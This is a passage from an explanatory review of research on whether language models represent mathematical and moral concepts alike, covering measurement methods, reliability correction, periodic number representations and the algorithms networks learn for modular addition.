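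Models also vary more on some evaluative concepts than on others. In *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models*, the similarity between the directions for fairness and cheating had a standard deviation of 0.43 across the 23 models, compared with 0.15 for sanctity and degradation. A list of mostly purity words could therefore give a different answer from a list of fairness words, so researchers should sample several areas and report the results for each.

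A study of a single language model offers a good pattern for this kind of matching. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) tests whether six kinds of moral concern share a direction inside OLMo-2 1B, a small open model, and compares them with six non-moral properties, including sentiment, tense and topic. Both groups have 32 training pairs per concept, the same type of neutral counterparts and the same fitting method. The directions for the moral concerns overlapped about 20 times as much as those for the other properties. Without the second group, the study could not rule out that the method, rather than morality, produced the overlap. However, moral sentences are also more emotional than sentences about tense or prime numbers, so a third list of words for feelings, such as "sleepy" and "startled", would help to separate emotion from evaluation.

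Matching can also hide part of the effect under study. For example, if mathematical words appear in more regular contexts because mathematics is exact, matching the lists for regularity would remove some of the difference that the study is meant to measure. It is therefore better to report the gap before and after each match.

### A ceiling and a floor

Even with matched lists, a score of 0.4 is hard to interpret on its own. A positive control, a list on which the models almost certainly agree, shows how high the score can go with these models and this method. Mathematics can't be the control because agreement on mathematics is part of the question, but names of animals or household objects would work. If two models score only 0.3 on animals, a score of 0.25 on moral words is high.

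The floor should come from real concepts that have nothing to do with the items. For example, a researcher could take the direction from "cruel" to "kind" in each model and rank the numbers from 1 to 100 along it. No number is kinder than another, but two models might still rank them somewhat alike because they learned similar word associations. If the two rankings correlate at 0.15, that is a sensible floor for rankings of acts along the same direction. The researcher can then express how far each subject's score is above the floor as a share of the distance from floor to ceiling.

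Untrained copies of the networks provide a second baseline. They have learned nothing, so any similarity between them comes from the design of the networks and the wording of the inputs. If they are more similar on the mathematical sentences than on the evaluative ones, perhaps because the mathematical sentences repeat more words, that part of the gap does not come from learned concepts.

### How unreliable measurement can reverse a ranking

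The last step is to measure how consistently each model represents the concepts when the wording changes. The researcher writes two sets of sentences for the same concepts, computes the similarities among the concepts from each set, and correlates the two sets of similarities within each model. Reliability is the share of the variation in similarities that comes from the concepts rather than from the choice of sentences. If the correlation is r, the reliability of the average over both sets is 2r/(1 + r), by the Spearman–Brown formula.

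Low reliability in either model reduces the correlation between them. The psychologist Charles Spearman proposed a correction in 1904:

corrected similarity = observed similarity / √(reliability in A × reliability in B).

Correcting for reliability can reverse the ranking of mathematics and morals. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two models have an observed similarity of 0.60 on mathematics and 0.45 on morals, and that the reliability in each model is 0.90 for mathematics and 0.60 for morals. The corrected similarities are 0.60/0.90, or 0.67, for mathematics and 0.45/0.60, or 0.75, for morals. In this example, each model represents moral sentences less consistently than mathematical ones, but the stable parts of those representations are more alike across the two models. Spearman meant the formula for correlations, so it suits RSA better than CKA or neighbour overlap.

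*Vision Models Predict Urban Scene Appraisal with Limited Neural Alignment* (2026) applies the same correction to real data. One vision model's arrangement of urban scenes had a correlation of 0.390 with the average arrangement in people's brain activity. The vision model always gives the same output for the same picture, so the correction used only the reliability of the brain data, which was 0.732. The corrected correlation was 0.390/√0.732, or 0.456.

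A language model produces the same vectors each time it reads a given sentence, but a paraphrase can change them a good deal. In *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026), words on related topics formed robust clusters in three of four models, but true synonyms did so in only one. Consistency can evidently vary between models, so researchers have to measure it in each one.

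Using more sentences makes the measurement more reliable. Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026), in *From Stories to Features*, had language models write stories about 1,036 pairs of opposites, such as honesty and deception. For each pair, they averaged a model's vectors over the stories on each side and subtracted one average from the other. With eight stories per side, two vectors made from different stories about the same pair had a cosine similarity of only 0.39 to 0.47. By the general Spearman–Brown formula, 16 times as many stories should raise this to between 0.91 and 0.93, which is the range they found with 128 stories per side.

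Given a new story from each side, the eight-story vectors already put the two in the right order 81 to 93 per cent of the time. A probe can therefore classify well within one model even though its direction is mostly noise. Comparing such probes across models would make the models seem to disagree.

The correction can fail badly when reliability is low. Li and Ni (2026), in *Measured or Real?*, applied it to two scores for how difficult a picture is for an image classifier, separately for each of 100 classes of pictures. In 70 classes, the corrected correlation fell outside the possible range of −1 to 1, and the largest was about 24,000. This happened because the correction divides by the estimated reliabilities, some of which were close to zero. Li and Ni recommend correcting only when both reliabilities are significantly above zero, and then dividing by the upper end of each reliability's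 confidence interval. In simulations with 500 items, this reduced the mean squared error from 0.105 to 0.048.

Their more cautious rule could undo the reversal in the invented example. If the upper bounds were 0.93 for mathematics and 0.75 for morals, the corrected values would be 0.65 and 0.60, so mathematics would again be higher. Short lists give wide intervals, and the data may not be enough to tell which order is right.

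The formula also assumes that the two models' errors are independent. If both models read the same sentences, an odd phrase may skew both in the same direction and raise the observed similarity. Li and Ni avoid the equivalent problem by taking their two scores from different training runs. Here, the researcher could use one set of sentences for model A and the other for model B.

Averaging results across settings can hide real differences between them. On a set of science questions, Li and Ni found that the language model Qwen2-1.5B trailed Llama-3.2-3B by 3.8 percentage points when the prompt contained no solved examples, but led by 16.6 points when it contained two. On average Qwen2 was 6.4 points ahead, which hides the reversal. A comparison of mathematical and evaluative concepts should therefore report results separately for English and Chinese sentences, and for base and chat models.

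Moral sentences are also harder to reword without changing their meaning. "Seven plus five" and "the sum of 7 and 5" mean the same thing, but "he stole the bread" and "he took the bread without asking" differ in moral weight, so a model may be right to represent them differently. The reliability estimate would count that difference as noise, and the correction would then overstate how much the models agree on morals. Having people rate the paraphrases for moral equivalence beforehand would reduce the problem.

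### Mathematics as an exception among reasoning problems

A few studies partly make this comparison by scoring several kinds of concept with one measure. Only one, *Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026), uses a large set of real mathematics problems. Usama and Chang gave 800 problems to 16 language models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. A quarter of the problems were school mathematics, and the rest concerned science, common misconceptions and everyday situations. The main analysis used 14 of the models. For each of the 91 pairs, Usama and Chang computed CKA from the vectors at the last token of the question. They counted a problem as hard if at most four of the 14 models solved it and as easy if at least ten did.

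In mathematics, similarity was higher on the easy problems (0.89) than on the hard ones (0.76). In the other subjects it was lower on the easy problems, by 0.110 in science, 0.084 for misconceptions and a negligible 0.007 for everyday situations. Usama and Chang's explanation, which is close to the contravariance principle, is that arithmetic has few correct algorithms, whereas there are several ways to reason through a science question. They proposed it after seeing the result and say it needs independent validation.

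If the exception is real, it goes against the simple claim that having an agreed answer is enough to make models more alike as they succeed, because the science questions have correct answers too. The number of ways to reach the answer would also have to matter.

The result may also be an effect of sample size. Each subject had only 200 problems, which Usama and Chang divided into three levels of difficulty. The chance level of CKA is higher when there are fewer inputs, so if fewer mathematics problems were easy than hard, the easy ones could have scored higher for that reason alone. Neighbour overlap and SVCCA showed the same exception, but their chance levels also depend on the number of inputs. Repeating the analysis with equal numbers of easy and hard problems in each subject would show whether sample size explains the result.

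Usama and Chang also divided each model at the first layer where a probe could predict better than chance whether the model would answer correctly. Average CKA was 0.875 before this point and 0.274 after it. The size of the drop is uncertain, because they report a similarity of 0.917 in deep layers in another analysis in the same paper. Still, a comparison between mathematics and values could easily go wrong if the researcher measured them at different depths.

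When Usama and Chang trained the probe for correctness on one model and tested it on another, it was right 66 per cent of the time, only slightly better than the 62.9 per cent from always guessing the more common outcome. After they deleted the directions the probe used, only 1.5 per cent of the models' answers changed, though this test used just the five problems that all 14 models had solved. On a wider set, which at least ten models had solved, 5.5 per cent changed. The models evidently made little use of the information about correctness in those directions. Representational similarity, measured by CKA, was higher on problems where two models gave different answers (0.951) than on those where they gave the same answer (0.906).

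The main reason for caution is that untrained versions of the networks scored higher than the trained ones on both similarity measures. Their average CKA was 0.864, compared with 0.612 after training, and their neighbour overlap was 0.592, compared with 0.435. A raw score of 0.76 or 0.89 is therefore not evidence by itself that models have learned the same thing. The untrained baseline covers all 800 problems together, so it doesn't show whether untrained networks are also unusually alike on easy mathematics.

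None of the four sets of problems is evaluative. Even the questions about misconceptions concern matters of fact. The study gives some support to the idea that mathematics is special among subjects with correct answers, but it provides no evidence about how much models would agree on values.

### Impressions of grey furniture

A study of product design comes closer to comparing formal and evaluative concepts, though it uses pictures. Bux, Rios and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language Models Agree on the Affective Qualities of Shape?*, tested six models that place pictures and words in a common space. The researchers rendered 4,950 objects from ten categories, including chairs, jars and cars, in plain grey from eight angles, so colour and material could not affect the results.

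For each pair of opposite adjectives, such as "elegant" and "messy", the researchers subtracted one word's vector from the other's to get a direction, then ranked the objects in a category along it. They did this in every model and averaged the rank correlations between models over all 15 pairs of models. Seven adjective pairs were geometric, such as "tall" and "short". Another 32 were affective, describing the impression an object makes. The remaining 20, such as "sweet" and "sour", were irrelevant to grey shapes and served as a lower baseline.

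The average correlation was 0.441 for the geometric pairs, 0.364 for the affective ones and 0.135 for the unrelated ones. The affective average was about 75 per cent of the way from the unrelated average to the geometric one. Bux and colleagues repeated the test with other wordings and corrected the original figures for how much the rankings depended on the choice of camera angles.

| Test | Geometric | Affective | Unrelated | Share of distance covered by affective |
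|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite adjectives | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.14 | 75% |
| The same, corrected for reliability | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.18 | 77% |
| Adjectives in a phrase with the object's name | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.21 | 70% |
| One adjective without its opposite | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.21 | 32% |

The order of the three groups never changed, but the share fell to 32 per cent when Bux and colleagues used one adjective at a time. They explain that all of a model's word vectors have a large component in common, which cancels out when one word is subtracted from its opposite. Sentence form has to match across groups, because affective words in a phrase scored 0.44, the same as geometric words on their own. A researcher who used phrases for the affective words and bare words for the geometric ones could have found no gap.

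The choice of floor matters just as much. Random directions with no meaning gave a correlation of −0.003, while unrelated adjectives gave 0.135, because the models agreed to some extent even on which chairs are "sweet". Using random directions as the floor would have made the affective pairs seem to cover 83 per cent of the distance from floor to ceiling.

Models tended to agree more on a pair of adjectives when the objects in a category differed more in that respect. The correlation between agreement and the amount of difference was 0.78 for geometric pairs and 0.72 for affective ones. Clocks vary in shape, but mostly not in ways that the affective adjectives capture, and agreement about them was 0.54 on geometric pairs and 0.29 on affective ones. For jars, agreement was higher on the affective pairs, at 0.53 against 0.47. The same would apply to moral concepts. If all the acts on a list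 are about equally cruel, models will show little agreement about cruelty, whatever they have learned.

The group labels can also mislead. Some "affective" pairs are largely physical, such as "stable" and "wobbly" or "lightweight" and "heavy". "Luxurious" and "cheap", a clearer value judgment, scored 0.30, and "natural" and "artificial" scored 0.14, no better than the floor. "Honest" and "deceptive" and "polite" and "rude" were among the unrelated pairs. Their low scores concern cabinets and bottles, so they aren't evidence of whether models agree on honesty in people. Height and roundness are visible properties, far removed from arithmetic or proof.

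Given these limits, the study supports only the conclusion that models can agree on some evaluative impressions almost as much as on measurable properties of the same objects. Bux and colleagues didn't check the rankings against people's judgments, and agreement among models doesn't show that they agree with people. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) reports that 21 language models described abstract concepts much as one another did, broadly speaking, but differently from people. Even the best models had a correlation of only about 0.33 with people, compared with about 0.91 between people.

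### Emotions, dates and dispositions in language models

Two studies of language models include groups of concepts that resemble values. In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) compared the features that sparse autoencoders extract from pairs of models. They matched each feature in one model with the feature in the other that was active on the most similar set of tokens, then used SVCCA to test whether the matched features were arranged similarly. To study a topic, they kept only features that responded strongly to words from a list, such as "joy" and "shame" for emotions or "week" and "winter" for the calendar.

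Emotion features scored higher than calendar features in both pairs of models for which Lan and colleagues give detailed results. They led by 0.83 to 0.65 in Pythia-70m and Pythia-160m, two very small models, and by 0.60 to 0.54 in Google's Gemma-1-2B and Gemma-2-2B. But the emotion groups were much smaller, with 24 features against 126 in Pythia and 35 against 105 in Gemma, and small groups score higher by chance. When Lan and colleagues shuffled the matches, emotion features scored 0.15 in Pythia and 0.12 in Gemma, while calendar features scored 0.07 in both. After subtracting these chance scores, emotion features still lead by 0.68 to 0.58 in Pythia, but by only 0.48 to 0.47 in Gemma.

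The results change again under a second measure, RSA. In the Pythia pair, emotions scored 0.46 and the calendar only 0.09, but a separate group of month names scored 0.76. Whether emotions score higher than dates therefore depends on which date words the researcher chooses. The results also depend on the models. Country names had the second-highest SVCCA score of six topics in Pythia, but in Gemma their score was not significantly above chance.

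The matching method only works if both models divide text into the same tokens, so Lan and colleagues could only compare closely related models. It also keeps only features that closely match one in the other model, typically about a fifth of them, which biases the results towards agreement on every topic. The autoencoders add noise too. Two that Lan and colleagues trained on the same Pythia model from different random starting points had an average similarity of 0.376 at matching layers, though these had seen far less text than the ones in the main comparison. Emotions and dates are also imperfect stand-ins for values and mathematics. Four of the 24 emotion features in Pythia-70m responded to "free", which may have more to do with prices than with feelings. The study gives reason to doubt that orderly, conventional subjects always produce more agreement, but it is weak evidence that emotional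 subjects produce more.

Scherbakov and colleagues come closest to a direct test. They compared their 1,036 pairs of opposites across Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and Google's Gemma-2-9B. Within each model, they measured each pair's similarity to the other 1,035, then correlated these similarities with those for the same pair in another model. The median correlation was 0.987, and nine in ten pairs scored at least 0.967. "Setting boundaries" and "active listening" scored above 0.994. "Exact closed-form solution", one of the few mathematical concepts, was among the lowest, at 0.868, and "working backward from the goal" scored 0.896.

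The models agreed more on how people should treat one another than on a way of solving equations, which at face value is the opposite of what the claim predicts. But Scherbakov and colleagues chose their concepts for their relevance to AI safety, so nearly all of a mathematical concept's neighbors are traits and social behaviors. "Active listening" has dozens of close relatives in the set, and any model can place it near empathy and far from contempt. "Exact closed-form solution" probably has few, so its profile consists mostly of small differences among unrelated concepts, which models can more easily rank differently. Models might agree just as little on moral words in a set of a thousand mathematical terms.

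Much of the agreement is also coarse. The 1,036 vectors in Qwen vary mainly along about ten directions. The largest, which runs from bad to good, accounts for roughly 23 to 25 per cent of the variation in each of the three models, and the six largest correspond closely across all three. A profile correlation can be very high because two models agree on these few broad divisions. Vectors from two halves of the stories typically had a cosine similarity above 0.99, so noise is unlikely to explain the low score for closed-form solutions unless that vector is much less reliable than most.

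The stories may also have made the models look more alike. All three models read the same stories, and simple word counts could usually tell which side of a pair a story was on. Masking the 60 most distinctive words barely changed most of the ten vectors that Scherbakov and colleagues tested, so those vectors don't depend on just a few words. Running the same stories through untrained networks would show how much of the 0.987 comes from the text alone.

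The method could easily support a proper test. A researcher would add mathematical pairs, such as prime and composite or convergent and divergent, and measure each subject's profiles only against concepts from the same subject. Fables and diary entries suit honesty better than prime numbers, so both subjects would need a plainer format, such as short explanations. Scherbakov and colleagues spent about $500 generating all the stories, or 48 cents per pair. At that price, text for 200 mathematical pairs and 200 matched evaluative pairs would cost less than $200.

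## Numbers and arithmetic

Most of the detailed evidence on how models represent mathematics concerns whole numbers. Language models from different companies represent these in very similar ways, as points on circles. This is stronger evidence that models agree on mathematics if they also calculate in similar ways, and if the circles come from the numbers rather than from how people write them.

### Numbers on circles

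Dividing 37 by 2 leaves a remainder of 1, and dividing it by 5 leaves a remainder of 2. These two remainders determine the last digit, because only numbers ending in 2 or 7 leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 5, and of these only the ones ending in 7 are odd. Every last digit has its own pair of remainders because 2 and 5 have no common factor other than 1. This is a simple case of the Chinese remainder theorem.

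A network can store a remainder as a position on a circle. On a circle of period T, the number n sits at

( cos(2πn/T), sin(2πn/T) ).

If the period T is 5, adding 1 moves a number a fifth of the way round the circle, so 2, 7, 37 and 102 all land on the same point. If T is 2, odd numbers lie on one side and even numbers on the other. If T is 10, numbers with the same last digit share a point. Researchers call these periodic patterns Fourier features. In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) found them in the embeddings (the starting vectors for tokens) of several language models.

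*Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) used representational similarity analysis (RSA) to compare every pair of eight models from the OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Phi 4 families, both on their embeddings of numbers and on their embeddings of 1,000 random word pieces. Numbers scored higher in every pair, although some of the Phi models matched the others less well. The researchers also ranked the periods by their strength in each model, and the top 63 were the same in all of them.

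That perfect agreement is less impressive because Štefánik and colleagues chose 63 as the largest cut-off at which agreement was still perfect. Beyond a cut-off of about 250, the random word pieces agreed more than the numbers did. Random word pieces are also a poor stand-in for values, because they include fragments and words of every sort, whereas numbers form an orderly sequence. The comparison therefore doesn't show that models represent "seven" more similarly than "cruel".

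### The same peaks with and without usable numbers

Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, investigated where the periodic features come from and whether a model that has them has organised numbers in a usable way. Their first measure is the Fourier transform,

F(1/T) = (1/√N) Σ e(n) exp(−2πi n/T),

where e(n) is the embedding of the number n and the sum runs over all N numbers. A peak at period T means that the embeddings tend to repeat every T numbers.

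Every system examined that had learned from ordinary text had peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10. They included transformers from GPT-2 to Llama 4 and DeepSeek-V3, language models with other designs (Mamba, Falcon-Mamba, xLSTM and Kimi-Linear), and the older word-embedding models GloVe and FastText. The peaks also appeared without a model, in a plain count of how often each number occurs in the training text. Presumably people write 50 and 100 more often than 51 and 103, so the counts rise at regular intervals.

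The second measure is whether a linear probe can read a number's remainder from its embedding. Fu and colleagues prove that a peak is necessary for this but not sufficient. Their proof uses an artificial embedding that places each number on a line, at

e(n) = A × (remainder of n after division by T) + B × (number of whole Ts in n).

Let T be 10 and A be 5. The number 37 has a remainder of 7 and three whole tens, so it lies at 35 + 3B. If B is 0.03, all the numbers below 1,000 that end in 7 lie between 35 and 38, and those ending in 8 start at 40, so a probe can separate them easily. If B is 31, the numbers ending in 7 range from 35 (for 7) to above 3,100 (for 997), mixed in with numbers ending in other digits. The best linear probe is then right about 11 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. Yet the peak at period 10 is equally high in both cases, because it depends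 only on the average position of each group, and neighbouring averages stay 5 apart.

To find out when real models acquire readable remainders, Fu and colleagues trained networks of roughly 300 million parameters on the same 10 billion tokens of educational web text. Their tokenizer made every number from 0 to 999 a single token. They scored the probes with Cohen's kappa,

κ = (accuracy − 1/T) / (1 − 1/T),

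which is 0 for guessing and 100 per cent for a perfect probe. On the last digit, a transformer scored 85, which means that the probe was right 87 per cent of the time. Gated DeltaNet, a recent design that reads text one step at a time, scored 78. An LSTM, an older step-by-step design, scored about zero, even though its peak at period 10 was higher than the transformer's. Its numbers varied so much in other respects that the variation swamped the periodic signal, as in the example with B at 31. Adding residual connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer unchanged, lifted the LSTM to 39 on the last digit and 85 on odd versus even.

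Fu and colleagues then kept the transformer and changed the text.

| Change to the training text | Last-digit score (κ, %) |
|---|---|
| None | 85 |
| At most eight numbers visible together | 77 |
| Text cut into pieces of 64 tokens | 72 |
| At most two numbers visible together | 53 |
| Only one number visible at a time | 45 |
| Text cut into pieces of two tokens | 41 |
| Numbers exchanged for a run of numbers from other documents | 29 |
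| Every number replaced by a random draw | about 0 |

The peaks at 2, 5 and 10 survived all of these changes. Even the random draws kept each number as common as before, which is evidently enough to produce the peaks. Remainders were readable only when the model had learned which words and other numbers a number tends to appear with. When Fu and colleagues later taught both models addition with six and nine digits, the one trained on the original text learned much faster than the one trained on random draws.

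The choice of optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the weights during training, changed the scores but didn't remove either property. The transformer scored 85 with Muon and 72 with AdamW, while Mamba-2 scored 77 with Muon and 80 with AdamW.

The tokenizer mattered most when the researchers trained models on addition alone, where it determined whether either property appeared. It splits nine-digit numbers into pieces of up to three digits, so the model has to produce the sum piece by piece. Each piece is a sum modulo 1,000 (the remainder after division by 1,000) with a possible carry. Models trained this way developed the usual peaks and near-perfect scores for 2, 5 and 10 with both optimizers. With three-digit numbers, every number and every sum is one token. In those models, the location of the peaks varied with the optimizer and the random starting point, and the probes stayed near chance.

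These two experiments bear on the argument that mathematics makes models alike because it has few solutions. Both tasks are addition, where every problem has one right answer, but the models converged only when the format forced them to break the addition into parts. Having one right answer is therefore not enough by itself to make models converge.

The results also weaken matching periods as evidence that models agree. An LSTM has the same peaks as a transformer even though a probe can't use its number representations, so the perfect agreement that Štefánik and colleagues found on the strongest periods could come from how common round numbers are. Their RSA result is harder to dismiss because it compares the similarities among all the numbers, but number frequency could also have raised that score.

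### Clocks and pizzas

Two networks can arrange numbers in the same circles and still add them differently. Researchers have studied this mostly in small networks trained only on modular addition, which is addition on a clock face. On a 12-hour clock, 5 + 9 gives 2. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) cites seven studies to support its remark that such networks reliably arrange the numbers in a circle.

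In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how one of these networks computes its answers, by a procedure now known as the clock. It adds angles. Starting at 5 o'clock and turning through nine more hours leads to 2 o'clock. In coordinates, this requires the identity

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β,

so the network has to multiply the coordinates of one number by those of the other.

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, described an alternative called the pizza procedure, which averages the two points. The average lies inside the circle, as toppings lie inside the edge of a pizza. The average of 5 o'clock and 9 o'clock lies in the direction of 7, and doubling 7 gives 14, which is 2 on the clock. Averaging requires no multiplication, and the remaining steps need only absolute values, which ordinary network layers compute easily. The method fails for numbers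 on opposite sides, such as 3 and 9, because their average is the centre, which has no direction. Networks can get round this by using several circles on which the numbers come in different orders.

Networks appeared to learn one of two procedures for modular addition, depending on their design and training settings, and some seemed to contain both. This suggests that the same task doesn't always produce the same solution, even when the task is as exact as modular addition.

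Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, extended the task to groups. A group is a set of operations in which combining any two gives an operation in the set, such as the 120 ways to reorder five objects. The network receives two operations and has to name their combination. Mathematicians can assign a matrix to each operation so that multiplying the matrices corresponds to combining the operations. Chughtai and colleagues proposed that the networks look up a matrix for each input, multiply the two, and compare the product with every possible answer. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the procedure reduces to the clock.

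Chughtai and colleagues found signs of this procedure in both architectures they tested, on all seven groups. But a group usually has several suitable sets of matrices, and networks with identical designs and training data learned different ones. The number of sets learned also varied across 50 training runs on the reorderings of five objects, though two was the most common. They call this weak universality, meaning that the networks share a family of solutions, but which of them each network learns is partly arbitrary. Two such networks could score low on geometric similarity while working on the same principle.

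### The search for one algorithm

Later work tried to reduce the variety. Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, had studied the same kind of network as Chughtai and colleagues but explained it differently, using cosets, which are equal-sized blocks into which a group divides, such as the odd and even hours on a clock. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that the matrices only shuffle a small, fixed set of learned vectors, a structure both accounts had missed.

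In an unusually strict test of their explanation, Wu and colleagues turned it into a program that takes a network's weights and proves a minimum accuracy, three times faster than trying every input. For reorderings of five objects, the program guaranteed at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 per cent of the networks, while the earlier accounts alone yielded no useful guarantee. The program could not guarantee 95 per cent accuracy for the remaining networks, so they may use other mechanisms or the explanation may lack details.

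*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that clock, pizza and plain networks all approximate the Chinese remainder theorem. Each circle narrows the answer to a set of rough candidates, and combining several circles leaves one, much as two remainders left only 7 as the last digit of 37. The networks do this even when the modulus is prime, which rules out exact blocks of equal remainders. In all three kinds of network, the number of circles needed grew only with the logarithm of the modulus, as the theory predicts.

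Whether this makes them one algorithm depends partly on how abstractly we describe it. McCracken and colleagues compare them to a standard method for searching a graph, which programmers can implement with different data structures. A loose enough description would fit any correct method of addition, but their description makes a prediction that could have turned out to be false. They don't know why the simplest networks, with a single hidden layer and no learned embeddings, use every available circle while the others use only a few.

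In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) examined a clock network and a pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had trained, looking at the inputs to the neurons that share a circle. In both networks, two dimensions accounted for more than 99 per cent of the variation in these inputs, and the points filled the same kind of disc, which is the pizza pattern. They then trained hundreds of networks to add modulo 59 and recorded which pair of numbers activated each neuron most. By a standard measure of distance between distributions, the clock and pizza designs were only about 0.02 apart, while a plain network that adds its two inputs was 0.10 from the pizza design and 0.12 from the clock design. They conclude that the clock, though possible in theory, does not arise naturally in these networks.

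The exception was a network design that receives its two numbers side by side instead of added together. It arranged the pairs on a torus, the surface of a doughnut, in four dimensions. A linear map can flatten the torus into the disc but can't turn the disc back into the torus. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues count both shapes as members of one family. By the stricter measures of geometric similarity, though, the networks differ even though their task is unambiguous.

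### Addition in language models

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) found a clean procedure for addition in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B. There was less reason to expect one in large language models, because they learn arithmetic alongside everything else. Kantamneni and Tegmark tested the models on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Llama answered 98 per cent correctly, GPT-J 81 per cent and Pythia 77 per cent.

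In all three models, a helix could describe how a number is represented. The helix combines circles of periods 2, 5, 10 and 100 with a straight line along which numbers increase. To add 37 and 45, the model turns each circle. On the circle of period 10, turning five steps from 7 gives 2, and on the circle of period 100, turning 45 steps from 37 gives 82. Neighbouring numbers lie close together on the large circle, so the small ones help to tell 82 from 81 and 83.

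To test whether the models use the helix, the researchers changed the first number in a sum, then overwrote the model's internal state at that number with the state that the fitted helix predicts for the original number. The score of the original answer rose by 7.2 points, compared with 8.3 when they restored the real state and 3.1 when they used a polynomial curve instead of the helix. In GPT-J, they also found that attention heads, which move information between tokens, carry the two numbers to the end of the prompt. Later layers then build a helix for the sum, and the last layers turn it into an answer.

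The helix accounts less fully for arithmetic in general. A summary of the model's states that made no assumption about their shape did better than the helix on dividing by 5, multiplying by 1.5 and solving x − a = 0. Kantamneni and Tegmark examined individual components closely only in GPT-J. They also cite Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues, who attribute arithmetic in the same three models to a collection of heuristics in particular neurons rather than to a single algorithm. A helix for the sum shows that the model has computed the sum, but its layers could have done so in more than one way. Among the small networks, for example, the ones that researchers had labelled clocks turned out to look like pizzas.

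The training method can also affect whether the circles appear. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025), a model trained by one method arranged the ten digits in a pentagonal prism, with even digits on one pentagonal face and odd digits on the other. The digits showed no obvious pattern in a model trained by another method.

### Mathematics or decimal notation

Of the periods 2, 5 and 10, ten is the base of the numerals that nearly everyone uses, and 2 and 5 are its factors. People probably count in tens because they have ten fingers. If the models agree on these periods because they all read decimal numerals, their agreement partly reflects a shared writing system.

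Several findings support the objection. Levy and Geva could not recover a number's value directly from a model's internal states, but could recover each of its decimal digits (*Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, 2024, as reported in *Modular Arithmetic*, 2025). *Modular Arithmetic* itself finds that models also do simple sums digit by digit, with separate circuits for different digit positions. *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?* (2025) asked six language models how similar two numbers are, and found that their answers mix distance in value with similarity of the written digits. The number 199, for example, is closer to 200 in value but closer to 999 as a string of digits.

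Fu and colleagues tested the objection by training models on six-digit addition in other bases. In base 15, 37 is written as 27, meaning two fifteens and seven. A number's remainders after division by 3 and 5, the factors of 15, determine its last digit. Probes on the base-15 model were perfect for 3, 5 and 15, while those on the decimal model were perfect for 2, 5 and 10. The base-16 model had peaks at arbitrary periods, and its probes stayed at chance. Fu and colleagues explain that 16, which is 2 × 2 × 2 × 2, doesn't split into factors without a common divisor, so the problem doesn't break into smaller independent ones. This is probably not the whole explanation, because a prime such as 59 doesn't split either, and small networks trained to add modulo 59 still use circles.

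The little other evidence on number bases suggests that convention and mathematics both contribute. The notation determines which remainders are useful, and number theory explains why they are enough. Models trained on the texts of a society that counted in base fifteen would probably also agree with one another, but they would use different circles from models trained on our texts.

Larger models learn some properties of numbers that decimal notation doesn't show. Fu and colleagues ran probes on the embeddings of eight published models, five of which appear here.

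| Model | κ for 2 | κ for 10 | κ for 3 | κ for 9 | κ for 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 100 | 99 | −10 | −9 | −13 |
| Mamba-2.8B | 100 | 100 | 99 | 31 | 6 |
| Falcon-Mamba-7B | 100 | 100 | 49 | 3 | −8 |
| Llama-3-8B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 11 | −10 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100 | 100 | 99 | 92 | 84 |

All the models are nearly perfect at judging divisibility by 2 and 10, which depends only on a number's last digit. Their scores on 3 range from below chance to perfect, even though adding up a number's decimal digits shows whether it is divisible by 3 or 9. No rule that simple works for 7, and only DeepSeek-V3, by far the largest model, scores well on it. This may be a first sign of agreement on numbers independent of their notation, but one model's result can't establish agreement. So far, the models agree most on the divisors that are easiest to check from the decimal digits.

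Models also use circles to represent concepts outside mathematics, such as the months of the year. Štefánik and colleagues trained a probe for periodic features on all but one of the days of the week, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for each day. It placed six of the seven days correctly in every model, and 11 of the 12 months, but at most eight of the ten words from "one" to "ten". The comparison is slightly unfair because the number words don't form a cycle as the days do. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) reports that Llama uses base-10 addition to reason about cyclic concepts.

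The decimal objection does not apply to the small networks. Chughtai and colleagues trained theirs with an arbitrary label for each operation, so there were no digits to copy and no web text to learn from, and reorderings of five objects have no customary notation that could have produced the matrices. The networks' agreement on a family of procedures therefore has to come from the task and from the way networks learn. This is the best evidence in this area that mathematical structure can make networks alike, although these networks learned nothing else and the details of their procedures still varied by chance.

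The evidence from language models mostly concerns small whole numbers, usually below 1,000. Usama and Chang's school problems cover a wider range of mathematics, but the results are only overall similarity scores. Counting and adding are also the part of mathematics that people practise and write down most. We can't infer from the circles that models use to represent last digits whether two models represent a limit, a proof or a logical implication similarly.

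## Moral concepts

Two groups of researchers have tried to transfer value-laden concepts from one language model to another, and their results seem to conflict. One group moved probes for ethical theories to a second model without translating between the models' coordinates, and the probes failed. The other group did translate between coordinates, and its steering vectors for concepts such as fairness worked about as well in a new model as that model's own vectors. The translation step explains most of the difference in results.

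### Probes for ethical theories

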